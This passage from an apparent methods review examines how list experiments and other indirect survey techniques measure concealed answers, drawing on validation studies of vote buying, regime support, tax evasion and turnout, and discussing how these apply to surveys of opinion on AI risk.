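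It's unclear why the face-to-face survey found so much less than the online ones. Repression increased between 2012 and 2020, which would make people more careful. Tang's list also gave weaker protection, since an observer could check some of the harmless items, such as going to a sports match every week. Interviewers have seen people count items on their fingers, which gives their answers away. But online respondents may pay less attention, and careless answers can widen the gap.

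*In Government We Trust*, by Huang, Intawan and Nicholson, used an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people pair the government with positive or negative words. The Chinese public showed implicit trust in the government, but this was unrelated to the trust that people reported. The result counts against the idea that support is entirely faked. But it can't show how many people lie in surveys, because a quick positive association may differ from a considered opinion.

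*Revealed and Concealed Repression* (2025), which reviews survey evidence from autocracies, concludes that people may falsify their preferences less than researchers commonly assume. It also concludes that ordinary questions may sometimes be more accurate than list experiments. The Russian results support the first conclusion better than the Chinese results. On present evidence, the 14-point average for support of authoritarian regimes could easily be too high for Russia in 2015 and too low for China in 2020.

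### Vote buying and turnout

Thirteen of the 19 experiments on vote buying took place in Latin America. Chad Kiewiet de Jonge used the same item in ten of them, across eight countries. It said that a campaign had given the respondent a gift or done them a favor. In Bolivia in 2010, the direct estimate was 5 points higher than the list estimate, a difference that chance could explain. In Nicaragua in 2008, the same item produced one of the largest gaps in the whole group, where underreporting reached as much as 24 points. So researchers can't tell from the wording alone how much people will conceal.

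This variation fits the four conditions, because the penalty for selling a vote depends on local circumstances. Blair and colleagues also cite research on Russia in which respondents may worry about how their employer would react. An employer who pressures staff to vote a certain way can punish them at work, even if the authorities take no interest.

Respondents who falsely claim to have voted have much less to fear. Whether someone voted is public record in many places, so the state doesn't need a survey to find out. Respondents probably worry about how they look to the interviewer, to family members within earshot and to themselves, and the penalty is shame at having neglected a civic duty. The average gap is 7 points, but the interval includes zero. Blair and colleagues conclude that sensitivity explains at most a small part of the error other researchers found by checking turnout claims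 against official records. Some of the remaining error may be self-deception, which a list experiment can't detect.

### Prejudice

Average sensitivity bias is not clearly different from zero for racial, religious or anti-gay prejudice. It is about 1 point for religious and anti-gay prejudice, and 4 points in the opposite direction from the one expected for racial prejudice. People should have an obvious reason to hide racist views from an interviewer, who will presumably disapprove, and Blair and colleagues write that they were "frankly quite surprised" by the results on prejudice.

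One explanation they offer is that people hold the views they report, at least on the narrow questions that researchers asked. The other is that the list gives people too little cover. Someone who wants to appear unprejudiced, even to themselves, can leave the sensitive item out of the count. In either case the direct and list answers would agree, so comparing them can't by itself distinguish honesty from equal concealment under both methods.

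The results on race suggest that the first explanation is too simple. Four of the nine experiments come from one US survey in 1994. People underreported negative attitudes by about 10 points on two policy questions, about race-based scholarships and black leaders asking the government for help. They overreported them by about 10 points on two personal questions, about interracial dating and a black family moving in next door. White Americans had little apparent reason to pretend to be angry about black neighbors, so a flaw in the lists seems more likely. Averaging the four results gives a figure near zero, which hides the gaps in both directions.

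The experiments are also noisy. Blair and colleagues say that, for most subjects, they can rule out average biases of 10 or 15 points but not smaller ones. For each of the three kinds of prejudice, the interval rules out average underreporting of more than about 8 points, but 5 points would still be compatible with the data.

Average bias can also be near zero because different groups find opposite answers embarrassing. *When Sensitivity Bias Varies Across Subgroups* (Hatz and Randahl, 2024) examines this problem, using as its main example the claim that fraud decided the 2020 US election. Democrats who believe the claim and Republicans who doubt it may both be reluctant to say so. Suppose a sample contains equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, and 10% of the Democrats falsely deny believing the claim while 10% of the Republicans falsely profess to believe it. A direct question would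 then give the correct overall share of believers, even though one respondent in ten lied.

Hatz and Randahl used computer simulations to see how list experiments perform when groups misreport in opposite directions. Estimates of sensitivity bias moved toward zero, and a standard diagnostic test wrongly indicated that the list had failed. Researchers who trust that test may leave such experiments unpublished. The evidence that groups do this in real surveys is weaker. Several studies have found gaps that differ between groups, but Hatz and Randahl say none of the differences is large enough to establish statistically that the groups misreport in opposite directions.

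Staff at AI companies might hide alarm about AI risk, while members of a group that takes the danger seriously might hide doubts about it. These biases can cancel out in a survey that pools the two groups, so researchers should estimate the bias separately in each.

### Contested opinions in democracies

Researchers had good reason to suspect that some Americans were hiding their opposition to same-sex marriage, because support had risen so fast that part of the change might have come from opponents who had stopped admitting their view. In *Are Survey Respondents Lying about Their Support for Same-Sex Marriage?* (2016), Jeffrey Lax, Justin Phillips and Alissa Stollwerk tested this with a list experiment in a large national survey from 2013. They found no overall bias, either on marriage or in a second list about laws protecting gay and lesbian employees from discrimination. After looking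 for differences by party and religion, they concluded that any social pressure on the marriage question pushed answers in both directions.

*Did Shy Trump Supporters Bias the 2016 Polls?* (Coppock, 2017) found no clear sign of hidden support for Donald Trump, either overall or in any subgroup it examined. It tested a similar idea, the "shy Trump voter" explanation, which was that many polls underestimated Trump because some of his supporters were embarrassed to say they supported him. In a list experiment with 5,290 American adults in September 2016, estimated support for Trump was 29.6%, compared with 32.5% when people were asked directly. If many supporters had been hiding, the list estimate should have been higher than the direct one.

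These two tests are among the more relevant to AI risk because they concern opinions that people expected to bring social disapproval but little real punishment. However, Trump supporters may have had many people around them who agreed with them, which would make their opinion easier to admit than that of a lone skeptic in a close-knit group. Each experiment could also have missed a bias of a few points.

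Some list experiments in democracies have reported large gaps. Katherine Coffman, Lucas Coffman and Keith Marzilli Ericson surveyed Americans online about sexual orientation and attitudes toward gay people. With the list, respondents were 67% more likely to disapprove of having an openly gay manager than when asked directly, and 71% more likely to say that discrimination in hiring should be legal. These are relative increases, so the gaps in percentage points are smaller. If 15% had expressed disapproval directly, a 67% increase would be a gap of 10 points.

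These results come from a large sample that didn't represent the American public. Four of the team's items also make up most of the last row in the table above, where the average gap is 2 points in the unexpected direction. If people overstated their acceptance of gay managers and of laws against discrimination, some of the other items in that row must have shown gaps the other way, so quoting only the two large results would mislead readers about how much Americans conceal on this subject. Those two results do suggest that views about the workplace might be harder to admit than views about marriage, but two items can't establish that.

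### Culture and region

People in collectivist cultures may care more about fitting in and so adjust their answers more. That could explain why Junkermann and colleagues found smaller gaps in Western countries, and why culture mattered in Li and Van den Noortgate's results.

But the subjects differ by region too. Every experiment in the table on support for authoritarian regimes comes from Russia or China, and most of those on vote buying come from Latin America. Those on racial prejudice deal mainly with American questions. Comparing regions therefore partly means comparing fear of the state with fear of looking racist. To separate the effect of region from that of subject, researchers would have to ask the same question in many countries under similar political conditions. Kiewiet de Jonge's vote-buying surveys come closest, and they show large differences even within Latin America.

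The desirability of a trait also mattered in both meta-analyses, but it doesn't explain much by itself. Tolerance is as desirable as voting, but the list experiments on prejudice found almost no bias.

### What the large-gap subjects have in common

The subjects differ most clearly in who might punish the respondent. A government, party or employer could punish someone for their answer about supporting a regime or selling a vote, even long after the interview. With prejudice and turnout, respondents mostly risk embarrassment in front of the interviewer or in their own eyes. The preferred answer also tends to be much clearer for regime support and vote selling, because powerful institutions tell people which answer they want.

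This rule has exceptions. The Kenyans who hid the fact that money had decided their vote were probably embarrassed, since the same politicians and laws did not stop people from admitting that they had received money. The list experiments showed no hidden support for Navalny, though he was far more dangerous to support than most things in the table. The 32 overreporting experiments on other subjects also had a large average gap, so a large gap can't require a threat from the powerful, unless all of those subjects involve one.

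For questions about AI risk, the subject may therefore matter less than who is being asked. A member of the public has nobody in particular to fear when asked about AI catastrophe. But an employee who thinks their company is endangering the world has an employer who obviously cares about the answer, and may risk their career by answering honestly if they believe the employer could find out what they said.

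## Could the measured gaps be too small or too large?

The gap between a direct question and a list experiment contains chance error as well as sensitivity bias, and nearly all of the chance error comes from the list. Blair and colleagues give a formula for each type of question. In simplified form, with N respondents:

variance of the direct estimate = p(1 − p) / (N − 1)

variance of the list estimate = [t(1 − t) + 4V + 4C] / (N − 1)

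Here p is the share who report the trait when asked directly, and t is the share who really have it. V is the variance of the number of harmless items that apply to each person, and C is the covariance between that number and having the trait. The standard error is the square root of the variance.

Suppose that half of the population has a trait, the direct question is off by 10 points, and 2,000 people take part. For the direct question, the numerator is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, which gives a standard error of 1.10 points. For the list, Blair and colleagues use average values from past experiments, 0.75 for V and 0.025 for C. These give a numerator of 0.25 + 3 + 0.1 = 3.35 and a standard error of 4.09 points. Dividing 3.35 by 0.24 gives the factor of 14 mentioned earlier, so a list would need about 28,000 people to match the precision of 2,000 direct answers.

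The harmless items that give people cover also add most of the noise, contributing 3 of the 3.35. Their variance is multiplied by four because giving each list to only half of the sample doubles the variance of each average, and subtracting one average from the other doubles it again.

In a survey of 1,000 people, a bias must exceed about 16 points for a comparison of the two questions to have an 80% chance of detecting it, which is the usual standard. The formulas imply that a true bias of 6 points, roughly the pooled average, would reach statistical significance in only about one in six surveys of that size. Raising that chance to 80% would take nearly 8,000 people, who would be hard to recruit from a small profession.

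Small surveys also exaggerate the biases they detect. With 1,000 people, a gap has to be about 12 points or more to be statistically significant. If the true bias is 6 points, any significant result in the right direction will therefore be about double the true bias or more.

Blair and colleagues checked how many of their 264 experiments were large enough, given the biases involved. For 98 of them, the direct question would probably have come closer to the truth than the list. Another 107 were large enough to improve on the direct answer but too small to show reliably that there was a bias. Only 59 were large enough for both. (The check assumes that every experiment used the standard design, so it is a bit harsh on those with better ones.)

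Better designs can reduce the variance considerably. Besides using Miller's two lists, researchers can cut it by 40% to 55% by choosing the harmless items carefully. For example, they can include two items that rarely apply to the same person, so that most people's counts are similar. Peter Aronow and colleagues, cited by Blair and colleagues, reduced the variance by 12% to 50% by asking people directly first and using the list only for those who didn't admit to the trait. The largest reduction, 88%, came from a study of an antiabortion ballot measure that used the actual vote totals, but researchers rarely have such data on the things people hide.

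### Why a gap near zero doesn't show honesty

Blair and colleagues can rule out average biases of 10 or 15 points for most subjects, but noise also prevents them from ruling out smaller ones. The standard error of the average is about 3 points for religious prejudice, which has 12 experiments. Acceptance of gay people has only five experiments and a standard error of 9 points, so even 15 points of bias in one direction remains possible.

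These results don't show that there is no bias, because studies can fail to detect bias that exists. Blair and colleagues warn against reading their own conclusion as "no bias."

More data would reduce this uncertainty but would not correct errors that push the gap in a consistent direction, which are the more serious worry. The table shows how the main errors of this kind change the result.

| Source of error | List estimate | Gap where people underreport | Gap where people overreport |
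|---|---|---|---|
| Random answers | Moves toward 50% | Too large if the trait is rare | Too large if the trait is common |
| Undercounting on the longer list | Too low | Too small | Too large |
| Overcounting on the longer list | Too high | Too large | Too small |
| Giving the same false answer on the list | Moves toward the direct answer | Too small | Too small |
| Changing the count to disown or embrace the item | Too low for shameful items, too high for admired ones | Too small, or even reversed | Too small, or even reversed |
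| Opposite biases in different groups | Correct | Overall gap too close to zero | Overall gap too close to zero |

### Careless and confused answers

People who pick a number at random will average 2 on a list of four items and 2.5 on a list of five. That difference of half an item makes it look as if half of them have the trait being measured. If 10% of respondents answer this way and 84% of the population supports a leader, the list estimate falls to about 81%, a gap of 3 points even if nobody lies. Researchers mostly study things that are either rare and embarrassing or common and admired, and in both cases random answers make the gap too large.

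Other kinds of carelessness can be worse. *List Experiment Design, Non-Strategic Respondent Error, and Item Count Technique Estimators* (Ahlquist, 2017) considers people who give the highest number available. They answer "four" if given the short list and "five" if given the long one, so the subtraction counts them all as having the trait. Ahlquist chose this error because it does the most damage, and doesn't claim it is common.

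Ahlquist mainly criticizes a statistical model for estimating what kinds of people have the trait. The model assumes that anyone who gives the highest possible count on the long list really has it. But researchers design lists so that few people give that count, because it reveals that they have the trait. Of the 653 Kenyans who heard the list with "received money", only 12 answered "five". If a few of those answers were mistakes, the model would still treat those people as certain cases and could be badly wrong about who sells their vote. In simulated surveys of 1,000 people, both the model and simple subtraction gave biased results when some respondents made this error, but the model did worse. Statisticians have since developed versions of the model that allow for careless answers.

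The best way to measure false positives is to ask about something true of almost nobody. Höglinger and Diekmann (2017), in *Uncovering a Blind Spot in Sensitive Question Research*, did this with 1,685 members of a German online panel. When asked directly, none of 548 people reported receiving a donated organ, and two of 547 reported having had Chagas disease, a tropical infection. The crosswise model estimates were 8% and 5%.

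The same survey asked about heavy drinking, and the crosswise estimate was 12 points higher than the direct one. Some of that difference could come from the same errors that falsely counted people as organ recipients, although researchers usually assume that a higher estimate is more accurate.

In the similar test by Wolter and Diekmann, which also covered dengue fever, the crosswise estimates averaged 10.7% across the German students and the Swiss panel. In the Swiss panel, 58% of respondents hardly read the instructions, spending less than 30 seconds on them. Their false positive rate was about 13 percentage points higher than that of the other Swiss respondents. Rushing made no difference among the students, so their false positives must have had another cause.

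The harmless questions were the cause. The crosswise model works only if researchers know what share of people will answer yes to them. Wolter and Diekmann assumed that 84.5% of people have a mother whose house number starts with a digit from 1 to 6, because low first digits are more common in many kinds of numbers. When they asked the Swiss panel directly, only 65% said their mother's did.

An error like this can have a large effect. If nobody has had the disease, people whose mother's house number starts with 1 to 6 should say that their two answers differ, and everyone else should say "match". The researchers expect 15.5% to say "match" but get 35%. When they apply the formula, that surplus produces an estimate that 28% of people have had the disease. The assumed shares for the survey's other harmless questions were closer to the measured ones, so the overall figures were lower. When Wolter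 and Diekmann used the measured shares instead, the students' false positives were no longer distinguishable from zero, and the Swiss ones fell considerably.

List experiments did much better on the same items. Five of the six estimates were not clearly different from zero. The sixth, for the share of the Swiss panel who had received an organ, was 9.6%, perhaps because some people thought the item was about being willing to donate one. This is good evidence that lists don't usually create large false positives, although each estimate is noisy enough that an error of a few points could go unnoticed.

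Direct questions had false positives too. For each of the three conditions, between 1.8% and 3% of people in the Swiss panel claimed to have had it, and excluding the fastest respondents cut these figures by about half. If an online poll finds that 2% of people hold some extreme opinion, all of them may be people who answered without reading the question.

Supporters of the crosswise model reply that the problem is how researchers have used it. In *Can detailed instructions and comprehension checks increase the validity of crosswise model estimates?*, Meisters, Hoffmann and Musch tested whether fuller instructions and comprehension questions reduce false positives. They did for well-educated respondents but not for less educated ones. That would be encouraging for a survey of scientists, but it doesn't make the estimates already collected with shorter instructions more reliable.

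### Longer lists can lower the count

The low list estimates for Fidel Castro, mentioned earlier, come from checks by Frye and colleagues. They also used lists to ask about two other politicians whom Russians had no obvious reason to lie about, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev and Pavel Grudinin, a businessman who had run for president as a Communist. If the lists worked, the direct and list estimates should have been about the same.

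| Politician | Survey | Direct question | List estimate | Shortfall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castro | 2015 | 60% | 51% | 9 |
| Castro | March 2021 | 56% | 34% | 22 |
| Brezhnev | June 2021 | 61% | 39% | 22 |
| Grudinin | June 2021 | 30% | 18% | 12 |
| Castro | June 2022 | 54% | 40% | 14 |
| Castro, with statements in place of politicians | June 2022 | 54% | 23% | 31 |

The list estimate was too low every time. For the last row, Frye and colleagues replaced the other politicians with statements such as knowing someone who had visited Cuba, in case lists of politicians were causing the low estimates, but the shortfall got larger.

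Random answers can't explain this, because they would move an estimate toward 50%. With the list, the estimate for Castro fell from 56% to 34%, well past 50%, and the estimate for Grudinin moved further away from 50%.

Many people may have given the same number whichever list they saw. Someone who feels they support "one or two" of these politicians might say "one" without going through the names. Such people add nothing to the difference between the lists, so they lower every estimate by the same percentage. The three estimates from 2021 are all between 60% and 64% of the direct figure, as we would expect if nearly four in ten respondents answered this way. The estimates are too noisy to confirm this explanation, and the 2015 and 2022 results would require different proportions of such respondents.

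This reduces the estimated overreporting of support for Vladimir Putin. In June 2022, the list of historical leaders put his support 21 points below the direct answer, and the comparable list put Castro's 14 points below. When the lists used statements instead of politicians, the shortfalls were 29 points for Putin and 31 for Castro. Subtracting Castro's shortfall from Putin's leaves 7 points of apparent overreporting in the first case and none in the second. Each of these differences could be off by 12 points or more through chance, so some concealment is quite possible, but far less than the unadjusted gaps of 20 to 30 points.

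An undercount of this size would also mean that a fair number of people were hiding their support for Alexei Navalny, because the list estimate of his support roughly matched the direct answers. Frye and colleagues find this more believable than the alternative, that Russians were afraid to be honest about Castro and Brezhnev but not about Navalny.

Longer lists can also push the count up. In *Placebo statements in list experiments*, Riambau and Ostwald (2020) asked people in Singapore about being invited to dinner with the prime minister, which had happened to practically none of them. Wolter and Diekmann report that the list estimate was 12%. Frye and colleagues also cite an online study in Russia, similar to their own, in which the list overstated support for Putin.

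So researchers have no standard correction to apply to old results. A general undercount as large as the Russian one seems unlikely. If list experiments generally undercounted by 12 to 22 points, those on things that people hide would mostly show large gaps in the wrong direction, but they average 3.5 points in the expected direction. An undercount of about 4 points is more plausible, and it would explain why average overreporting looks so much larger than underreporting.

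### People who still hide

A list protects respondents less than it seems to. In Kenya, 46.6% of people who heard the four harmless items answered "one", compared with 36% of those who also heard "received money". The difference of 10.6 percentage points must be people who answered "two" instead of "one" because they had taken money. They make up about a quarter of everyone who answered "two" on the longer list. By the same arithmetic, 38% of those who answered "three" had taken money, as had 52% of those who answered "four" and everyone who answered "five".

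Respondents don't do this calculation, but they may sense that a higher number looks worse. Anyone who leaves out the sensitive item for that reason gives the same false answer on the list as on the direct question, which makes the gap too small. Overreporting can have the same effect, because someone who pretends to support the government when asked directly can also pretend on the list.

Some people may lower their count by more than one. The political scientist L. J. Zigerell suggested this in 2011 to explain odd results on racism in the United States. Someone who despises racism might worry that others could take an honest "two" to include the racist item. To be safe, they might say "one" or "zero" instead.

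Rinken and colleagues may have found a case of this in Spain. In 2020 they asked 1,965 people how many groups on a list they felt antipathy toward. The list included labor unionists, multimillionaires, compulsive gamblers and drug dealers, and for half of the sample it also included immigrants. Overall, an estimated 12.4% felt antipathy toward immigrants based on the list, compared with 15.9% who said so when asked directly. Taken literally, this would mean that Spaniards exaggerate their prejudice.

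The team found the explanation when it split the sample by ideology. Among people in the center and on the right, the list estimate was about 8 points higher than the direct answer, which would be expected if some were hiding their antipathy. Among people on the left, 5% expressed antipathy directly, but the list estimate was minus 11%. A negative share is impossible, so unless chance produced the result, some people on the left must have counted fewer of the other groups when immigrants were on the list.

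Chance is a real possibility, since the negative estimate is significant only at the 90% level and the 8-point gap isn't significant at all. Rinken and colleagues think carelessness is less likely. Both groups took about the same extra time on the longer list, 4.9 and 4.7 seconds, and it's hard to see why only people on the left would get confused. The researchers think a radical-right party's recent gains had made immigration such a partisan issue that people on the left wanted to leave no doubt about their position.

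If this is common, it could help explain why list experiments on racial prejudice average 4 points in the wrong direction. In a survey on AI risk, committed members of a group that takes the danger seriously might also lower their count if the list included "AI risk is exaggerated", and the result would understate how many members privately agree with that statement.

List experiments can't correct for people who misreport to protect their own view of themselves, since they still know which items they counted. This also makes the measured gap too small. When the question is about behavior, such as voting, their answer is clearly an error because it contradicts what they did. For opinions it's less clear. An engineer at an AI company who avoids thinking through how dangerous their work might be may have no hidden alarm to report. A survey that records them as unworried is arguably correct,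 even if a week of reflection would change their mind.

### Opposite biases that cancel

Opposite biases can leave the overall share correct, as in the earlier example of Democrats and Republicans, but they still distort comparisons between the groups. Suppose a survey asks 500 employees of AI companies and 500 members of a group that takes AI risk seriously whether an AI catastrophe is likely. Among the employees, 40% think so but only 30% say so. Among the group's members, 70% think so but 80% say so. Across the whole sample, 55% say a catastrophe is likely and 55% believe it, so the overall gap is zero. But the direct answers put the two groups 50 points apart when the true difference is 30.

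Even partial cancellation can mislead. In simulations by Hatz and Randahl, the estimated bias shrank quickly toward zero even when the group that pretended to have the trait was fairly small. It also shrank, though less, when that group answered honestly, because honest answers pull the average bias toward zero.

Combining direct and list answers to reduce noise makes the estimate worse when some people falsely claim the trait. Such methods assume that nobody does this, so they count every direct "yes" as true. In the simulations, they generally overestimated how common the trait was, while simple subtraction still gave the right share.

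We still don't know how often biases cancel in practice. The Spanish study shows that a total can hide different patterns on the left and right, but the problem on the left seems to have been with the list. If Rinken and colleagues are right, people on the left distorted their list counts, which is different from lying when asked directly.

Estimating the bias separately in each group would remedy this, but noise makes that difficult. According to Blair and colleagues, a list experiment with 2,000 people can reliably detect a difference between two groups only if it exceeds 20 points, and with 3,000 people the threshold is still about 18. In the AI example, the biases in the two groups differ by 20 points, and by the formulas above, even a survey of 2,000 people would miss that difference about a third of the time. Hatz and Randahl therefore advise researchers to decide in advance which groups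 might have opposite reasons to misreport, and to word the item so that at least one of them has no reason to do so.

### What the design test can detect

Defenders of list experiments can point to the design test that 160 of 166 experiments passed. The test uses the same logic as the Kenyan calculation, that adding one item should either raise a person's count by one or leave it unchanged. The share of people at or below a given count should therefore never be larger for the longer list than for the shorter one, and it should never be so small that some people's counts must have risen by more than one. If either happens by more than chance would allow, the list fails.

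Both Kenyan lists satisfy these conditions. Six failures out of 166 is low, since a test with the usual threshold could wrongly fail as many as eight even if all 166 lists were flawless. This is good evidence that most published lists don't have serious problems.

But the test can't detect many of the errors described above. If 24% of Kenyans had taken money and a sixth of them left one item out of their count, the answers would look the same as if 20% had taken money and everyone had counted correctly. The test is also weak in small samples. The Spanish list passed despite the estimate of minus 11% on the left. Ahlquist shows that careless answers can seriously distort estimates from real surveys that pass the existing tests.

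A more demanding check is a placebo list, a second list experiment about something nobody has a reason to hide. Researchers see whether its estimate matches the answers to a direct question. Frye and colleagues think this should be standard practice, and say that without it they might have made strong and possibly wrong claims about how many Russians were hiding their opposition to Putin. Researchers can also give the control group an extra item that is true of nobody, so that both lists are the same length.

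These checks matter most for the largest reported gaps. The surveys in China that found 25 to 30 points of overreported support for Xi Jinping might be right, but a list experiment in Russia produced a similar gap for Fidel Castro. For AI risk, a list experiment that found 20 points of hidden alarm would be hard to interpret unless the same respondents' direct and list answers matched on a harmless question, such as whether they find AI useful for writing email.

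## Where records exist, how far from the truth are people's answers?

For some subjects, researchers can look up the truth instead of relying on indirect questions. Marked electoral rolls show who voted, tax authorities know which firms filed a return, and a blood test can detect smoking. *The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025) collects studies on crime, money, education, health, honesty and voting that check each respondent's answer in this way.

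Checking individuals reveals two kinds of error. The false negative rate is the share who deny something among people for whom it is true, such as tax evaders who say they paid. The false positive rate is the share who report it among people for whom it is not true, such as honest taxpayers who say they evaded. Together with the true share, these rates determine how far off the survey is:

underreporting = (true share × false negative rate) − (share for whom it is not true × false positive rate)

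A comparison of totals shows only the result of this subtraction, which can hide a lot of lying. In one online dice game with 382 players, 4% cheated and 4% later said that they had cheated, so the total was right. But 29% of the cheaters denied it. About 1% of the honest players said they had cheated, and because there were so many honest players, this was enough to make up the difference. (There were only about 15 cheaters, so the 29% is very rough.)

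Totals can also mislead because researchers usually compare a survey with official figures for the whole population, which mixes nonresponse bias with misreporting.

### Error rates by subject

The table shows results for direct questions, using the figures that Bursztyn and colleagues compiled. For education, vaccination and voting, it counts the people who had *not* done the admired thing, so a false negative always makes the respondent look better.

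| Subject | Behavior | True share | Share who reported it | False negative rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | Social security fraud | 100% | 19–25% | 75–81% | – |
| Crime | Tax evasion by Ugandan firms | 43% | 9% | 85% | 5% |
| Crime | Drunk driving in the past year | 100% | 54% | 46% | – |
| Crime | Past criminal conviction | 100% | 58% | 42% | – |
| Money | Bankruptcy in the past year | 100% | 71% | 29% | – |
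| Money | Receiving unemployment benefits | 100% | 87% | 13% | – |
| Education | No tertiary education (Norway) | 63% | 57% | 12% | 4% |
| Health | Smoking (female soldiers) | 26% | 19% | 33% | 2% |
| Health | Smoking during pregnancy | 15% | 13% | 18% | 1% |
| Health | Not vaccinated against Covid (Quebec) | 33% | 31% | 8% | 2% |
| Honesty | Cheating in a prediction game | 24% | 2% | 90% | 0% |
| Honesty | Cheating in a dice game | 4% | 4% | 29% | 1% |
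| Voting | Not voting (Norway, 1969–2021) | 14% | 11% | 26% | 1% |

Where the true share is 100%, researchers surveyed only people with a record of the behavior, so there could be no false positives.

Wherever both error rates are known, errors that make respondents look better are at least about three times as common as errors that make them look worse. Forgetting could explain some of this, since people forget things they did more easily than they remember things they didn't do. But forgetting would also lead voters to say they hadn't voted, and hardly any voters say that. Few players can have forgotten that they had just cheated in an online game, either. So most of the imbalance probably comes from a wish to look good or stay out of trouble.

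People can also give wrong answers without lying. Canadian adults reported 49 minutes of physical activity where motion sensors recorded 23, but many of them may be bad at judging how much they move. In another study, 65% of people said they would return money they had received by mistake, but only 32% did. The people who said they would return it may have meant it when they answered.

Denial is most common for crime and for one of the cheating games, and much less common for legal but slightly embarrassing things, such as receiving unemployment benefits. The figures on bankruptcy and drunk driving date from 1976 and are based on only about 60 people each.

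The 42% who did not report a conviction had little to hide from the state, which already had the records. Like nonvoters, they probably wanted to protect how others saw them or how they saw themselves.

### Tax evasion in Uganda

Outside the samples made up entirely of offenders, the largest of these errors in percentage points comes from Kampala, Uganda's capital. For *Lies in disguise*, Markhof, Dietrich and Vincent (2025) worked with the national and municipal tax authorities to link their records, then sent interviewers to 3,383 small and medium-sized businesses in two rounds, in 2023 and 2024. The interviewers checked that they had the right firm and read out an explanation of the taxes. In 87% of cases they spoke to the person who knew most about the firm's tax affairs.

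The registered plan, *Validating measurement approaches for sensitive topics with administrative tax data in Uganda* (Dietrich, Markhof and Vincent, 2023), lists two obligations: filing the national business tax and holding a municipal trade license. In the first round, firms were given a list experiment and a randomized response question. Half also got a direct question, and the other half got a version of it called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards people for answers that turn out to be more common than other respondents predicted.

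According to the records, 43% did not comply. These are the results that Bursztyn and colleagues give for three of the methods:

| Method | Estimated noncompliance | Share of noncompliant firms counted as noncompliant | Share of compliant firms counted as noncompliant | Firms classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 9% | 15% | 5% | 60% |
| List experiment | 20% | 25% | 16% | 59% |
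| Randomized response | 30% | 35% | 27% | 57% |

(Researchers can't classify any single firm from a list experiment. But they can split the sample by what the records show and calculate a separate estimate for each part. Among compliant firms, the estimate should be zero, so whatever it exceeds zero by is the false positive rate.)

The list experiment more than doubles the direct question's estimate of noncompliance, and randomized response more than triples it, but according to the records, about six in ten of the firms each method adds are compliant. Among 1,000 firms, of which 430 are noncompliant, switching from the direct question to the list adds about 106 firms to the estimate, and about 63 of them are compliant. Without the records, the list experiment would look like a clear improvement.

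Bursztyn and colleagues overstate a difference between 60% and 59% when they write that the list experiment significantly reduced accuracy. Markhof and colleagues conclude that the methods are almost equally accurate, although the methods' estimates are far apart. The indirect questions reduced lying but added about as many errors through confusion and carelessness. The Bayesian Truth Serum, which pays for truthful answers, didn't help either. It gave an estimate of 10% and classified 58% of firms correctly.

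None of the 95% intervals around these estimates includes the true figure of 43%. A researcher who used any one of these methods alone would have reported a fairly precise number that was at least 13 points too low.

The 85% false negative rate is also evidence against the idea that people readily admit to things that most people do. *The cost of bureaucratic fragmentation* (Dietrich, Markhof and Vincent, 2026) used the same city's tax records and found that only 14% of verifiably active firms complied with both tiers of government. Breaking at least one of the rules is therefore normal in Kampala, but few businesses told an interviewer that they did. They may have suspected that interviewers would pass their answers to the tax office, in which case admitting a common offense could still have cost them money. Some managers may also have wrongly believed that their firm had complied, so the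 rate probably includes a few honest mistakes.

### Turnout in New Zealand and London

Not voting is a much milder offense. Kuhn and Vivyan studied it in *The Misreporting Trade-Off Between List Experiments and Direct Questions in Practice*, using surveys conducted after the 2017 general elections in New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The New Zealand survey was mailed to people on the electoral rolls and got 3,455 responses. The British one was an online survey of 3,189 Londoners. The researchers could check the marked rolls to see whether respondents had voted for nearly all of the New Zealanders and 82% of the Londoners.

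Both surveys included a list experiment and a direct question. The lists mixed voting with other election activities, such as discussing the election with family or putting up a party's poster. The direct questions mentioned that a lot of people hadn't managed to vote, which made it easy to admit to not voting.

| Survey | Method | Nonvoters counted as voters | Voters counted as nonvoters | People classified correctly |
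|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | Direct question | 29% | 0.2% | 98% |
| New Zealand | List experiment | 39% | 7.5% | 91% |
| London | Direct question | 27% | 1.5% | 95% |
| London | List experiment | 43% | 7.9% | 87% |

When asked directly, more than a quarter of nonvoters claimed to have voted. There is no evidence that the list experiments reduced this, but they included few nonvoters, so the estimates are very uncertain. In New Zealand, the 95% interval for the list's false negative rate runs from 6% to 73%. There is better evidence that the lists increased errors among voters, at least in New Zealand. In London, the increase could be due to chance.

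Standard checks would have missed this. Both lists passed the usual diagnostic tests and seemed to bring the survey closer to the official turnout. In New Zealand, the estimate of nonvoting was 15.8 percentage points below the official rate with the direct question and 10.2 points below with the list. A researcher without individual records would have concluded that the list removed about a third of the error.

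False answers about voting account for only about 1.5 of the 15.8 points of error in New Zealand. Some 14 points arose because nonvoters were about 20% of the electorate but only about 6% of the people who answered the survey. The list experiment did worse than the direct question among respondents. It put nonvoting at about 10%, nearly 5 points too high, and about two-thirds of the "nonvoters" in that estimate had voted.

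In London, the list experiment came closer than the direct question to the true share of nonvoters in the sample. But nearly half of the people it counted as nonvoters had voted. These errors happened to offset the nonvoters it missed, and there is no reason to expect them to do so as closely in the next survey.

Kuhn and Vivyan use a simple model to work out when a list would do better. Suppose that everyone who pays attention answers the list truthfully, and that careless respondents add half an item to the difference between the lists, as they would if they picked numbers at random. The list then misclassifies half of the careless people. The direct question misclassifies everyone who lies. So the list makes fewer errors only if:

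true share × fraction who lie when asked directly > ½ × fraction who answer the list carelessly

Based on the false positives, Kuhn and Vivyan estimate that between 7% and 14% of their respondents answered the list carelessly or by mistake. By the formula, the list is more accurate only if sensitivity bias in the direct question exceeds 3.5 to 7 points. If 9% of people have the trait and 7% of respondents are careless, at least 39% of those with the trait would have to lie when asked directly. If 30% have the trait, at least 12% of them would have to lie.

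The pooled averages for list experiments, about 6 to 9 points, are therefore close to the level at which a list is no longer worth using. New Zealanders and Londoners are also relatively well educated, and Kuhn and Vivyan expect more careless answers in less educated populations.

### Cases where indirect methods came closer

Indirect methods have had successes too. Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro (2015), in *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions*, studied Mississippi's 2011 anti-abortion referendum, which respondents might not have wanted to admit voting against. The researchers asked people how they had voted using a direct question, a list experiment, randomized response and an endorsement experiment. In an endorsement experiment, everyone rates something, such as a politician, but a random part of the sample first learns of its connection to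 the sensitive matter. The difference in ratings between the two groups indicates what people think of that matter without anyone having to state a position.

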